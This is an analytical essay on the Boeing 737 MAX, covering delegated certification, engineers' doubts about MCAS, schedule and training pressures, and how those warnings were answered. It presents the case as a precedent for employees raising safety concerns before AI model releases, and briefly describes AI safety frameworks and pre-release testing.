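# Boeing 737 MAX employee warnings under schedule pressure as a precedent for AI releases

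## The 737 MAX, delegated certification and AI release decisions

The Boeing 737 MAX, a single-aisle passenger jet, is the fourth generation of a design first approved in 1967. It entered airline service in May 2017. Within two years, two of the jets had crashed, killing all 346 people on board, and regulators around the world had grounded the rest. Emails, meeting minutes and test records released afterwards showed that some of Boeing's engineers, pilots and managers had raised doubts about the airplane or the way the company was building it. Companies that build artificial intelligence now also have employees who look for dangers in a product while their managers prepare to release it, and some of them have objected. The MAX is an unusually well-documented case of what can happen to such objections.

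Most of that documentation comes from the US Congress. The main source is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from an 18-month inquiry that gathered about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and it reads like a case against Boeing and the FAA, which maintained that the airplane's certification had complied with the rules. The staff's politics matter little when they reproduce an email or interview transcript, although they chose which pages to quote. Their explanations of why managers acted as they did represent one side of a dispute.

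### New engines on an old airplane

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's European rival, launched the A320neo, an existing jet with new engines that promised up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing at first played down the threat. James Albaugh, who ran its commercial airplane business, told employees in January 2011 that he didn't think Boeing would put new engines on the 737, and that the right answer was probably an all-new small airplane towards the end of the decade. That spring the head of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing jets for more than ten years, phoned Boeing's chief executive to say the airline was close to a deal for hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing changed its mind, and by the end of August it had announced a 737 with new engines and had commitments for 496 of them. One industry analyst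 put the cost of adding new engines at about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new design.

The 737 sits low because it dates from the 1960s, when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage into the hold by hand. The engines on the previous model cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing mounted the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher on the wing. This changed how the airplane handled when its nose was high. The angle between the wing and the oncoming air is called the angle of attack, and if it grows too large, the wing loses lift and the airplane stalls. On the MAX, engine thrust at a high angle of attack tended to push the nose up further. Test pilots also felt the control column slacken during a high-speed turn that the FAA requires for certification, where the rules call for a smooth force.

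Boeing's remedy was flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the angle of attack rose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface at the tail, without any command from the pilots. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS acted on the reading of only one. Boeing gave MCAS more control over the stabilizer in 2016, and most MAX pilots did not know the software existed.

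On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air crew flying from Denpasar to Jakarta had to counter MCAS as it pushed the airplane's nose down. False readings from a refurbished sensor, which a mechanic had just fitted on the left side, had triggered the system. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat told the crew to flip two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain logged several warnings from the flight but did not mention using the switches. The next morning, a different crew took the same airplane out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the jet hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

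Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had no such history of trouble when it left Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. Its left angle-of-attack sensor began giving false readings soon after takeoff, and MCAS activated four times. The airplane crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so, and let it return to service in November 2020. By then Boeing had rewritten MCAS to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly.

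Pilot error seems to be at most part of the explanation for the two crashes, because the same software responded to the same kind of false signal twice in five months. In *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters*, a teaching case from MIT's business school, Sterman and Quinn (2023) recount that Boeing first responded to the Lion Air crash by pointing to the airline's maintenance and pilots, and that Congressman Sam Graves thought US-trained pilots would have handled both emergencies. Although maintenance did play a part at Lion Air, the captains of the two flights that crashed each had more than 5,000 hours on the 737, and the crew that survived needed a third pilot's help.

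### Who certifies an airplane

An airliner cannot carry passengers in the United States until the FAA has approved its design by issuing a type certificate. Because the MAX was a version of an already approved airplane, Boeing applied in January 2012 for an amended type certificate, a process that concentrates on what has changed. A paper Boeing submitted that June listed 201 significant changes and briefly mentioned MCAS among the changes to flight-control software.

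The FAA then decides which rules apply. A changed airplane must in principle meet the regulations in force on the day of the application, but the manufacturer can ask for exceptions, for instance where compliance would be impractical. Boeing asked for an exception to the modern rule on cockpit alerts, which would have required a system that helps pilots decide which of several simultaneous warnings to deal with first. An internal presentation from June 2012 described the consequence of full compliance as "considerable program cost and schedule risk". The FAA granted the exception. How much the MAX differed from its predecessor has remained a sensitive subject. In December 2019 the FAA's website still described the changes as minor, but the agency now describes them as "major changes".

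The next step is the long process of showing, system by system, that the design meets the rules. The FAA relies on the manufacturer's own staff for this. It has delegated such work for more than 50 years because it has too few engineers to check everything, and the people who know a new airplane best usually work for the company that designed it. Aviation authorities in other countries do the same. The FAA created the current form of delegated certification, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), in 2005. The FAA defines it as allowing a company "to perform specified functions on behalf of the Administrator", the head of the agency.

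The company sets up a separate unit inside itself. The regulation, available in the eCFR (the official online text of US federal rules), requires the company to keep a manual that sets out how it appoints, trains and audits the unit's members. Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization*, a law firm's overview, explains that the company pays the members' salaries, but they answer to the FAA whenever they act on the agency's behalf. At Boeing, they were called authorized representatives during the MAX program, while later official documents use "ODA unit member".

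Boeing therefore has two roles in certification. As the applicant, it has to show through tests and analyses that the design complies. Its authorized representatives then examine that evidence and, on tasks the FAA has delegated, decide on the agency's behalf whether the design complies. The FAA chooses which tasks to delegate and which exceptions to allow, and it reviews the representatives' work, paying more attention to the parts it considers risky. Only the FAA can issue the type certificate, and it keeps final responsibility for safety.

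The weak point is the line between the work the FAA delegates and the work it keeps. Delegation was meant to hand over well-understood, low-risk work so that the agency's engineers could focus on anything new or critical. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, and it issued the certificate in March 2017. Delegation on that scale was close to normal. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. Unions representing FAA staff had objected in February 2017, writing that trusting a company under heavy financial pressure to always make the right finding "contradicts human nature". Authorized representatives at Boeing reported undue pressure, which is interference by company staff with their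 independent judgement.

The evidence mostly supports the view that Boeing and the FAA followed the rules for approving the 737 MAX's design. A review by the FAA's own Boeing office, in draft a month before the second crash, found no noncompliance. An international panel that the FAA convened in 2019 concluded that the agency had followed its procedure for changed products, but that the procedure was poor at catching how many small changes add up. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argued that if a compliant airplane can crash twice in five months, the rules are at fault. It also conceded that not every failure by an authorized representative to pass on information had violated a regulation. A manager could therefore set aside many of the employees' warnings without doing anything illegal.

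Delegated certification continued after the crashes, and the FAA renewed Boeing's authorization for another three years from June 2025, according to AVweb's *FAA Extends Boeing's Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements*.

### The value of a day

Boeing had promised airlines the MAX by a set date and at a set price, and everyone on the program knew it. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the program from 2013 to 2018, had clocks put in the conference room where senior managers held their business and technical reviews. They counted down to the airplane's first power-up in the factory and its first flight. He told the House committee's staff that the clock was "an excitement generator" and that "one of the mantras that we had was the value of a day", while insisting that the team also had to be thorough. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, remembered the clock as a way to keep everyone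 on schedule. After the first flight in January 2016, Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options in appreciation of his work.

A clock on a wall proves little, since most large engineering projects have something like it. The cuts in test work say more. In July 2012, with the design still young, an internal presentation on lowering the program's costs dealt with three kinds of testing:

| Test work | Hours | What Boeing did |
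|---|---|---|
| Avionics regression testing (repeating tests on the electronics after a change, to catch anything the change has broken) | 2,000 | Cut |
| Support for flight tests | 3,000 | Examined a cut |
| Engineering flight-deck simulator | 8,000 | Examined a cut |

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing cut 2,000 hours of testing and "examined" two further reductions, so it would be wrong to count all three as 13,000 lost hours. The finding doesn't give the total number of test hours, so it doesn't show what share of testing was cut, and it doesn't link the 2,000 hours to the flaw in MCAS. It does show that managers were trying to save money by reducing test time in the program's first year.

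Boeing had a lot of money at stake in the MAX schedule. Its other big program, the 787, had accumulated production losses of more than $26 billion by early 2015. Moody's estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, and the company held more than 3,600 orders when the FAA certified the airplane. Boeing's promise that pilots of the older 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training directly affected the design, and its contract with Southwest Airlines included a financial penalty for breaking that promise.

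Many employees trace the change in priorities to Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, another US aircraft maker. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and rose to run Boeing, said in 2004 that he had meant to have it "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Sterman and Quinn retell the story of Carrie Conway, an hourly worker on the 787 family with 26 years at the company, who unwrapped a batch of parts and found them chipped and corroded. An inspector checked the warehouse and stopped production. Her boss told her to use the parts anyway. She and the inspector refused, and she ended up with a transfer out of the building. This is one worker's recollection about a different airplane, but it gives an idea of how a Boeing employee in 2012 might have expected to be treated for speaking up.

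Boeing did not always put the schedule first. In May 2017, days before the first delivery, it stopped flying the MAX because a supplier might have shipped faulty engine discs. Flights resumed within a week, and the delivery went ahead. The suspect part was easy to identify and the remedy was quick, whereas doubts about MCAS were harder to specify, and acting on them could have meant redesign and extra training.

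### How an AI company launches a model

An AI company's launch decision is its decision to make a model, or an update to one, available to users. The big developers have written rules for these decisions, usually called safety frameworks. They include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The details differ and change often, but the common idea is a set of thresholds. If a model proves able, for example, to give real help to someone making a biological weapon or to carry out serious cyberattacks, the company promises to have certain safeguards in place before it releases the model, and in some cases before it trains a more powerful one.

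Staff run internal tests to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. Some tests are scored question sets. Others give the model a task, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and record how far it gets. The company also does red-teaming, in which people or other AI models try to make the new model misbehave, by coaxing dangerous instructions out of it or persuading it to break its own rules. Outside specialists and government institutes sometimes take part, on terms they agree with the developer. Testers tend to get the model when the launch date is already close, because the version that will go on sale does not exist until training is nearly over, so much of the testing has to happen late.

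The test results go to the people who approve the release. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who also works for the company, decided whether the safeguards were sufficient. Companies normally publish a system card, which describes the tests, the results and the remaining risks, but users and outside researchers usually see it on launch day or later, too late to influence the decision.

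The rules for updates are less clear. A company may change a model many times after its release, and a safety framework typically requires a full new round of tests only when the change is big enough. The company also decides what counts as big enough.

Boeing paid its authorized representatives, but they acted for a regulator that could refuse the certificate. No US agency had to approve OpenAI's GPT-4o model before its release in 2024. OpenAI itself wrote the safety framework, ran the tests and set the date. An employee who thought the tests inadequate could tell a manager or, if the company had one that worked, use a speak-up channel (any internal route for safety concerns that bypasses the manager). If that failed, the employee could go to the board or the press, or resign.

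Boeing's engineers had a regulator to support them, at least on paper, but most of their doubts changed nothing before the crashes. So the main question about each warning, at Boeing and at the AI companies, is what happened after someone raised it, and why.

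## Engineers' warnings about MCAS, 2012–2016

Before the 737 MAX carried passengers, Boeing engineers asked how quickly a pilot would react if MCAS mistakenly pushed the nose down, whether one faulty sensor could cause this, and what would happen if MCAS did it repeatedly. These issues were central to both crashes. The emails and meeting notes recording the engineers' questions come mainly from the MCAS chapter of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report, which also includes many of the reasons colleagues gave for their answers.

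| Date | Who raised it | The doubt | The answer | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1, 2012 | A stability engineer, to two test pilots | Some pilots may react too slowly to a false activation | Boeing kept the lower hazard rating | Six internal documents, 2015–2018 |
| Dec 17, 2015 | An engineer who was also an authorized representative, by internal email | One failed sensor might be enough to trigger MCAS | One sensor met the standard for that rating | Boeing's internal safety process |
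| June 13–16, 2016 | The same engineer, after a test flight | MCAS fights the pilot and the airplane oscillates | "Easy fix" | Review meeting, June 22 |
| June 15, 2016 | An engineer with the title "AR Advisor", to colleagues | Sensor or speed readings may be false | MCAS would shut down; a week later, no need to redesign | Review meeting, June 22 |
| June 16, 2016 | Another engineer, to colleagues | Repeated activation may be a safety issue | Not safety | Review meeting, June 22 |

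### The ten-second pilot

Engineers certifying an airplane rate each possible failure by how bad its effects would be, from minor through major and hazardous to catastrophic, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. A catastrophic failure is one expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the airplane. Under FAA guidance, no single broken part should be able to cause a catastrophic failure, but a design may depend on a single part if the failure is rated lower. Boeing's rating for MCAS moving the stabilizer when it shouldn't therefore helped determine whether the system could depend on a single part.

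On November 1, 2012, an engineer in the group responsible for the MAX's stability and control emailed two Boeing test pilots about recent simulator sessions. The sessions had reproduced a runaway stabilizer, in which the tail surface keeps moving without the pilot's command, during the kind of tightening turn Boeing had built MCAS to handle. One pilot, helped by what the engineer called "teamwork", recognized and dealt with the problem in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the switch that cuts power to the stabilizer, and found the condition catastrophic.

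The engineer then gave the pilots two options. Boeing could rate the failure hazardous, assuming that pilots with training and knowledge of the system would respond quickly enough, or "step up to catastrophic," assuming that some pilots would not recognize the problem in time. Fortune (2020) also reported the email, from a copy that Bloomberg had seen.

Boeing continued to classify the failure as hazardous. Its reasoning appears in the coordination sheets, internal documents in which engineers set out the requirements for MCAS. The engineers first mentioned the simulator result in July 2015 and repeated it almost word for word afterwards. They wrote that pilots typically reacted in about four seconds, and that the failure was hazardous if pilots were trained to recognize it and worked as a team. If the reaction took more than ten seconds, they considered the failure catastrophic, because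 the crew could no longer stop the airplane from going too fast.

This answer was defensible at the time. FAA guidance presumes that pilots will recognize a runaway stabilizer and complete the procedure for it within four seconds. Boeing assumed that a false MCAS activation would look and feel like any other runaway stabilizer, a fault pilots know well. At a U.S. House hearing in October 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, called four seconds a longstanding industry assumption. John Hamilton, chief engineer of the commercial airplane division, said Boeing had looked at the ten-second case and then tested pilots in the simulator, where their typical reaction time was four seconds.

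A typical reaction time was the wrong test, though, because thousands of crews would fly the MAX and the lower rating was safe only if nearly all of them reacted quickly. One of the two pilots in the engineer's email reacted slowly, despite being a professional test pilot.

There was little evidence for the four-second figure. In 2019 the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. In a passage that the House committee quotes, the panel reported that it had found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on how fast pilots recognize and react to a fault. Accident records suggested that they might take much longer. The panel's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) recommends that the FAA update this guidance. The panel's chair, Christopher Hart, asked how well certification accounts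 for the startling effect of several alarms at once.

The simulator sessions left out the alarms that a faulty angle-of-attack sensor would set off. A false high reading from the sensor triggers MCAS and corrupts the airspeed and altitude displays. It also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that neither Boeing's safety assessment nor its simulator tests had examined how this combination would affect a crew. When the NTSB compared the two crashes with the earlier Lion Air flight that landed safely, it found that the three crews had responded differently and that none had responded as Boeing assumed.

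The 2012 email also stated that a quick response depended on pilots being trained in MCAS, or at least knowing about it. Boeing later got the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the rating did not change. Boeing could reply that a crew needed only to recognize a runaway stabilizer, whatever its cause. But Indonesia's investigators thought that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for the speed trim system, an older function that also moves the stabilizer automatically, but more slowly. Boeing's staff understood that a rating could depend on what a crew was told. According to notes from a May 2014 meeting, a failure of MCAS to work when needed would be minor with a cockpit warning and major without one.

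No one has shown that the simulator result reached the FAA. Boeing issued six coordination sheets that mentioned it, the last in June 2018, when airlines were already flying the MAX. At least four authorized representatives prepared, reviewed, approved or received copies of the sheets. Boeing told the committee it could find no record of having shared any of them with the agency. The committee conceded that no rule required Boeing to share them, but called the withholding "inconceivable and inexcusable", in a passage quoted by Business Jet Traveler, and argued for a rule requiring disclosure.

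### One sensor

Three years after the simulator sessions, in an internal email on December 17, 2015, an engineer who was also an authorized representative asked a different question: "Are we vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures with the MCAS implementation", or did some kind of check take place? (AOA stands for angle of attack.)

The design was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, because MCAS switched between the left and right sensors from flight to flight and did not compare their readings. Boeing kept that arrangement. Hamilton told the hearing that he had not received the email when it was written but had since talked with the engineer. He offered the email as evidence that Boeing's engineers "raise questions in an open culture". He said the question had gone through Boeing's process, which had determined that a single sensor was reliable enough for the hazard category.

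Hamilton's reasoning was valid on its own terms, but it depended heavily on the decision about the slow pilot. Boeing could use one sensor because it had rated the failure below catastrophic, and it had chosen that rating because it trusted pilots to react in about four seconds. With the higher rating, a single sensor would have been very hard to defend. Hamilton described a process that checked the sensor against the rating, but he didn't mention anyone checking the rating itself.

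The sensors are vanes that stick out from the fuselage near the nose, where birds and jetways can hit them. The House committee cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases of sensor damage on US airplanes since the early 1990s, and a CNN count of 216 reports since 2004 of sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. Neither figure is a failure rate, since neither accounts for the number of flights, and both were published after the crashes. But a designer clearly should have expected occasional sensor damage across a large fleet.

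Boeing had already built a more cautious MCAS for the KC-46, a refueling tanker it makes for the US Air Force. That version takes data from at least two sensors and can move the stabilizer only once each time it activates. It has limited power to push the nose down, and the pilot can switch it off by pulling back on the controls. DeFazio, the committee's chair, asked Muilenburg why the MAX had not used two sensors from the start. Muilenburg said Boeing had asked itself the same question "over and over" and would have decided differently if it had known then what it knew by 2019. He said the original idea was to extend the speed trim system of the previous 737, which had about 200 million safe flight hours.

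That is a sensible principle for small extensions of an old system, but the good record comes from the old system, which was never used for what Boeing designed MCAS to do. In March 2016, Boeing made the extension much bigger.

### The March 2016 redesign

MCAS originally could act only at higher speeds, in conditions that passenger flights rarely meet, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, so Boeing let MCAS act there too. Because the stabilizer has less effect at low speed, the software needed to move it further, and Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the old one.

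The program's senior leaders approved the change on March 30, 2016, after engineers presented it at Boeing's site in Everett, Washington. The same day, Boeing issued a new coordination sheet that gave the new limit and repeated the old simulator finding, including the ten-second result, in almost the same words. In it, Boeing's engineers kept their assumption about pilots even though they had changed the system that pilots would have to react to.

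The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans, or some of the documents it submitted for certification, to describe the low-speed expansion of MCAS. An engineer or regulator who relied on those documents, which included the preliminary safety assessment, would have been reading about the weaker MCAS. At the hearing, DeFazio said that Boeing hadn't tested the low-speed version with a failed sensor. This evidence doesn't establish the common charge that Boeing never analyzed what a false activation would do at the new limit, because someone there may have considered the stronger failure without writing it into those documents.

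Boeing says it informed the FAA and foreign regulators "on numerous occasions" that MCAS now worked at low speed, and that FAA staff saw the expanded version in flight tests. Its March presentation included a plan for FAA pilots to try the new software in a simulator in June and fly it in July. The panel agreed that the FAA had some knowledge of MCAS, but found that the information had gone in fragments to groups that weren't in contact with each other. None of the FAA's 88 issue papers on the MAX, which describe particular features for certification, was specifically about MCAS. The panel believed that the agency's engineers would probably have required one if they had known the details, and that it would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column.

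Hart said MCAS had changed from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system", and asked whether poor communication had kept people from thinking through the consequences. Boeing needed to revisit its earlier answers when it redesigned MCAS, because the new limit made a false activation or a slow reaction more dangerous than it had been when Boeing settled on a hazard rating.

### The June 2016 test flight

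On June 13, 2016, less than three months after the redesign, a test pilot flying a slow maneuver tried to trim the MAX, which means setting the stabilizer so that the airplane stays balanced without constant pressure on the control column. MCAS undid the setting. The engineer who had asked about the single sensor saw in a plot of the flight data that MCAS was making the airplane oscillate, which the engineer called "ratchiness". The engineer recommended filing a squawk, a record of a problem that Boeing tracks until someone resolves it, and one of the test pilots did so.

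Two days after the flight, an engineer with the title "AR Advisor" (AR is short for authorized representative) asked colleagues what would happen if MCAS received a faulty angle-of-attack or airspeed reading. One replied that "if they are faulty then MCAS shuts down immediately". The software might have been able to reject an obviously broken reading, but the reply was wrong about the more important case of a believable false reading. With only one sensor, MCAS could not tell such a reading from a true one.

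On June 16 another engineer asked whether the trimming problem was a safety issue or a certification issue. A colleague replied four days later, "I don't think this is safety", except that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up in "a large mistrim". In a large mistrim, the stabilizer pushes the nose up or down so strongly that the pilot must fight it with the control column. Both 737 MAX crashes later happened this way.

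Boeing held an "MCAS Review" meeting on June 22 to settle the questions. To fix the trimming trouble, one of two problems covered in the notes, the group decided to raise the angle of attack at which MCAS would act, so that it would not interfere at the speed where the test pilot had encountered the trouble. They judged this an "easy fix" with "no real requirement violation" and noted that it would reduce the work of demonstrating the airplane for certification. But the change would not have stopped MCAS from acting on a false reading well above the new threshold.

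The group also discussed a sensor that falsely read high and triggered MCAS, so by June 22 its members understood that this could happen. This contradicts the previous week's reassurance that MCAS would shut down. They concluded that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also be reacting, and that "MCAS is small in comparison". According to the notes, there was "No need to redesign to address this", and the changes were too minor to need further flight testing.

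The reviewers took the stick shaker as a reason to worry less about MCAS, but the NTSB later viewed the same alarms as part of a buildup of warnings that kept the crews from going straight to the right procedure. "Small in comparison" was also an odd description of a system whose limit had just risen from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

Boeing explained the decision in a written reply to the committee, saying that the technical experts and pilots involved had considered that a faulty sensor might activate MCAS repeatedly, and had decided that a crew could manage this with well-understood techniques. Boeing had told the FAA much the same in a presentation in December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, saying that its engineers and test pilots had deemed repeated activation "no worse than single unintended MCAS activation". Boeing traced this judgement to an email summary of the June 22 meeting and noted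 that the judgement did not appear in formal certification records.

The judgement holds if the pilot fully reverses each MCAS movement before the next one begins. Hamilton acknowledged at the hearing that Boeing had assumed pilots would do this. If the pilot reverses a movement only partly, or not at all, the next one starts from a worse position. Indonesian investigators found in a MAX simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter.

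### The chief project engineer

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, authorized the March redesign, although Boeing emails attribute the approval to Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the program. Teal told the committee's staff that when he approved MCAS, he did not know that it relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that it could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to react. He learned of the ten-second result only in 2020, while preparing for the interview, and Leverkuhn hadn't known of it either.

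In the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Interview of Michael T. Teal* (2020), Teal said that about 1,500 Boeing engineers worked on the MAX, divided among teams for systems, structures, propulsion, integration and interiors. They reported through their team leaders to a director of engineering, who reported to the program manager. Teal also reported to the program manager. He liked to say of the engineers that "None of them worked for me but all of them worked for me," because he was responsible for the airplane's requirements, design, testing and certification but no engineer reported to him.

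Teal signed off on the airplane's configuration, but he said he did not have technical expertise in every area and relied on the teams below him. They reviewed each proposal and brought it to him with a recommendation, and he typically approved it. Technical problems reached him through review boards if the people below him thought they should. He said the MAX had "a very open culture where people can bring up issues".

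That may well be true, and it still explains the gap. If the specialists considered a single sensor acceptable, they had no problem to report to Teal. A warning could reach Teal only if someone at each level thought the question was still open, and colleagues had already settled these questions. By the time Teal approved the redesign, the ten-second result had appeared in two coordination sheets, and the question about the single sensor was three months old.

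The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought the structure had weakened oversight and accountability. Large engineering companies often divide authority this way because one person cannot check the work of 1,500. Even so, a person approving software that moves the tail without a pilot's command could be expected to ask what triggers it. Teal also told the committee's staff that he did not believe he had briefed Muilenburg or other senior officials on MCAS before the MAX was certified.

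### Did Boeing know?

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) listed the ten-second test under "Culture of Concealment" when it announced its findings. Many news reports repeated that framing. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* was more careful, reporting that Boeing had learned during development that pilots might not quickly diagnose the malfunction, and had changed neither the design nor the pilot training in response.

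Boeing's own documents show that by June 2016 some employees knew that a false sensor reading could set off MCAS, that MCAS could act repeatedly, and that a slow pilot might lose the airplane. But no document shows that anyone at Boeing concluded this combination was likely to kill people and let the airplane go ahead anyway. The engineers who dismissed the doubts seem to have believed their own answers. CBS News reported that Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about pilot response time were incorrect.

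Most of the warnings are therefore better described as doubts that colleagues answered wrongly than as doubts that managers suppressed. The engineer who asked about the single sensor in December felt free to raise another concern in June, and the test pilot's report of a problem led to a meeting within nine days. These exchanges contain no order to stay quiet and no sign of punishment. The answers came quickly, from people who were closer to the design than any executive, except on the hazard rating, which engineers repeated on paper for three years. This is in some ways more worrying than suppression, because a rule against retaliation would not have helped, though a second group with the authority to reopen the hazard rating might have.

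The case for suppression is stronger for the ten-second result. Anyone at Boeing who read the coordination sheets could see it, but the FAA, the airlines and the pilots apparently never heard of it. The people who did not share it outside Boeing may have thought it unimportant, since they had already settled on four seconds as typical. The text of the committee's chapter on MCAS is more cautious than its heading. The staff wrote that it was difficult to know whether Boeing's silence about the test, and the removal of MCAS from the manuals, had been intentional deception or poor judgement.

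None of the emails about the sensor or the repeated activation gives the schedule as a reason for the answer, but schedule pressure may have had an indirect effect. By June 2016 the airplane was in flight testing, certification was less than nine months away, and a second sensor input would have required new software and more test flights. Those conditions would have made "easy fix" and "no additional flight testing" attractive conclusions in a meeting. But a group with no deadline could have made the same mistake if it shared the same assumption about pilots.

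Indonesia's investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, including a miscalibrated replacement sensor and gaps in maintenance records. One investigator said that if any one of the nine had been absent, the crash would not have happened. Boeing's defenders in Congress used this to spread the blame, but it also means that a second sensor input would probably have prevented the crash.

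Evidence of deliberate concealment is clearer in how Boeing described MCAS to outsiders. From 2013, its staff planned not to present MCAS externally as a new function, because doing so might lead to more certification work and pilot training.

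## The no-simulator target and the technical pilots

Boeing's staff wanted to keep pilot training short because the company had promised airlines that crews who already flew the previous 737, the Next Generation (NG), could move to the MAX after a brief computer course. That promise influenced how Boeing described MCAS to regulators and gave managers a reason to reject at least one safety proposal.

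### What Level B was worth

The FAA decides how much training pilots need to move from one version of an airplane to another, and assigns that training a letter grade. Level B is a computer course with no simulator. Boeing aimed for no more than 16 hours of Level B training, and the FAA later estimated that pilots could finish the approved course in about two. Michael Teal, the 737 MAX's chief project engineer, told House committee staff that Level B was a "design objective" of the program.

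Requiring simulator sessions would have been a serious obstacle because even in January 2020 there were only 34 full-motion MAX simulators in the world. Southwest had three for nearly 10,000 pilots, and American had one for the 4,200 who flew its 737s. Training every pilot could have taken years, and until then the airlines could not have freely assigned crews to both the MAX and older 737s.

Southwest, the first US customer, had the promise written into a contract signed in December 2011. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained the terms from the airline. Boeing would pay $1 million for each MAX it delivered if, for any reason, Southwest's pilots could not fly the old and new 737s interchangeably. If the FAA required simulator training, or more than ten hours of training of any kind, Boeing would also pay the direct training costs beyond ten hours.

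In January 2017 Southwest had firm orders for 200 airplanes and options on another 191. At $1 million per airplane, Boeing stood to lose $200 million on the firm orders, or $391 million if Southwest exercised every option, not counting training costs. Moody's estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the loss would have been 7 or 8 percent of its earnings on every Southwest jet.

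Boeing signed that contract a month before it applied to certify the MAX, and more than four years before the FAA ruled on training. In a July 2014 press release, it said NG pilots "will not require a simulator course", although the FAA had not yet ruled on training. Boeing had made the same promise in slides for Ethiopian Airlines in March 2014, with a small note that certification was pending.

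Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the program, said safety was the reason for the target. Leverkuhn said a pilot who flies an NG from Houston to Kansas City and then a MAX to Detroit should not have to keep remembering which airplane it is. That is a good reason to make the two airplanes handle alike, but a poor reason to skip training on the remaining differences. Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that pilots should first face such emergencies in a simulator.

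Teal also said that a regulator's demand for more training would have been a sign that Boeing had "failed in meeting our requirements" for a safe airplane. If others on the program thought the same way, asking for simulator training would have sounded like saying the design was flawed.

### "A new function"

In May 2013 Teal emailed senior leaders a list of significant risks to the program. One was that the changes on the MAX might require training above Level B, and he named the effect of MCAS on the autopilot as a concern. He later told the committee's staff that he did not recall MCAS ever being a training concern.

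A little more than two weeks after that email, several employees met to discuss MCAS. According to a summary sent on June 7, they feared that emphasizing it as "a new function" could bring a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the older speed trim system, keep the name MCAS for internal use, and make sure a presentation to the European regulator matched. An authorized representative approved the plan, which the summary's author said would avoid "driving additional work due to training impacts and maintenance manual expansions".

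Boeing has a reasonable answer to the charge that it hid MCAS. The software was technically part of the speed trim system. Boeing told the committee in September 2020 that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had described it as new. In July 2014 two of its pilots gave Southwest a 75-page training presentation that included two slides on MCAS.

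The FAA knew that MCAS existed but did not review it in more detail. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, this was because Boeing had presented MCAS to the agency as a modification of speed trim that would act only in limited conditions.

The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group in Seattle, which would decide on training, thought Boeing's plan for Level B training was insufficient. In May 2015 the group's manager sent headquarters a memo listing six MAX systems that might need more than Level B, including some that would probably need a simulator. MCAS was not on the list. The manager also complained that Boeing had argued for three years that it couldn't meet the latest certification rules because of their effect on crew training.

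The FAA eventually accepted Level B for all six systems, so it might have accepted Level B for MCAS too. But Boeing would first have had to tell the people deciding on training what MCAS did and what could activate it.

### Synthetic airspeed

An airplane measures its airspeed with small tubes that stick out near the nose, where birds can hit them and debris can block them. Synthetic airspeed is a second figure that a computer calculates from other data, such as the airplane's weight and angle of attack. If the two figures disagree, the airplane's automatic systems can stop using the suspect data. Boeing had already installed synthetic airspeed on the 787.

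In February 2013 a Boeing employee discussed with a 737 technical pilot how the MAX might get a version of it. The pilot replied that making it standard would drastically change a checklist that crews must memorize, and would probably "jeopardize the Program directive to maintain Level B training".

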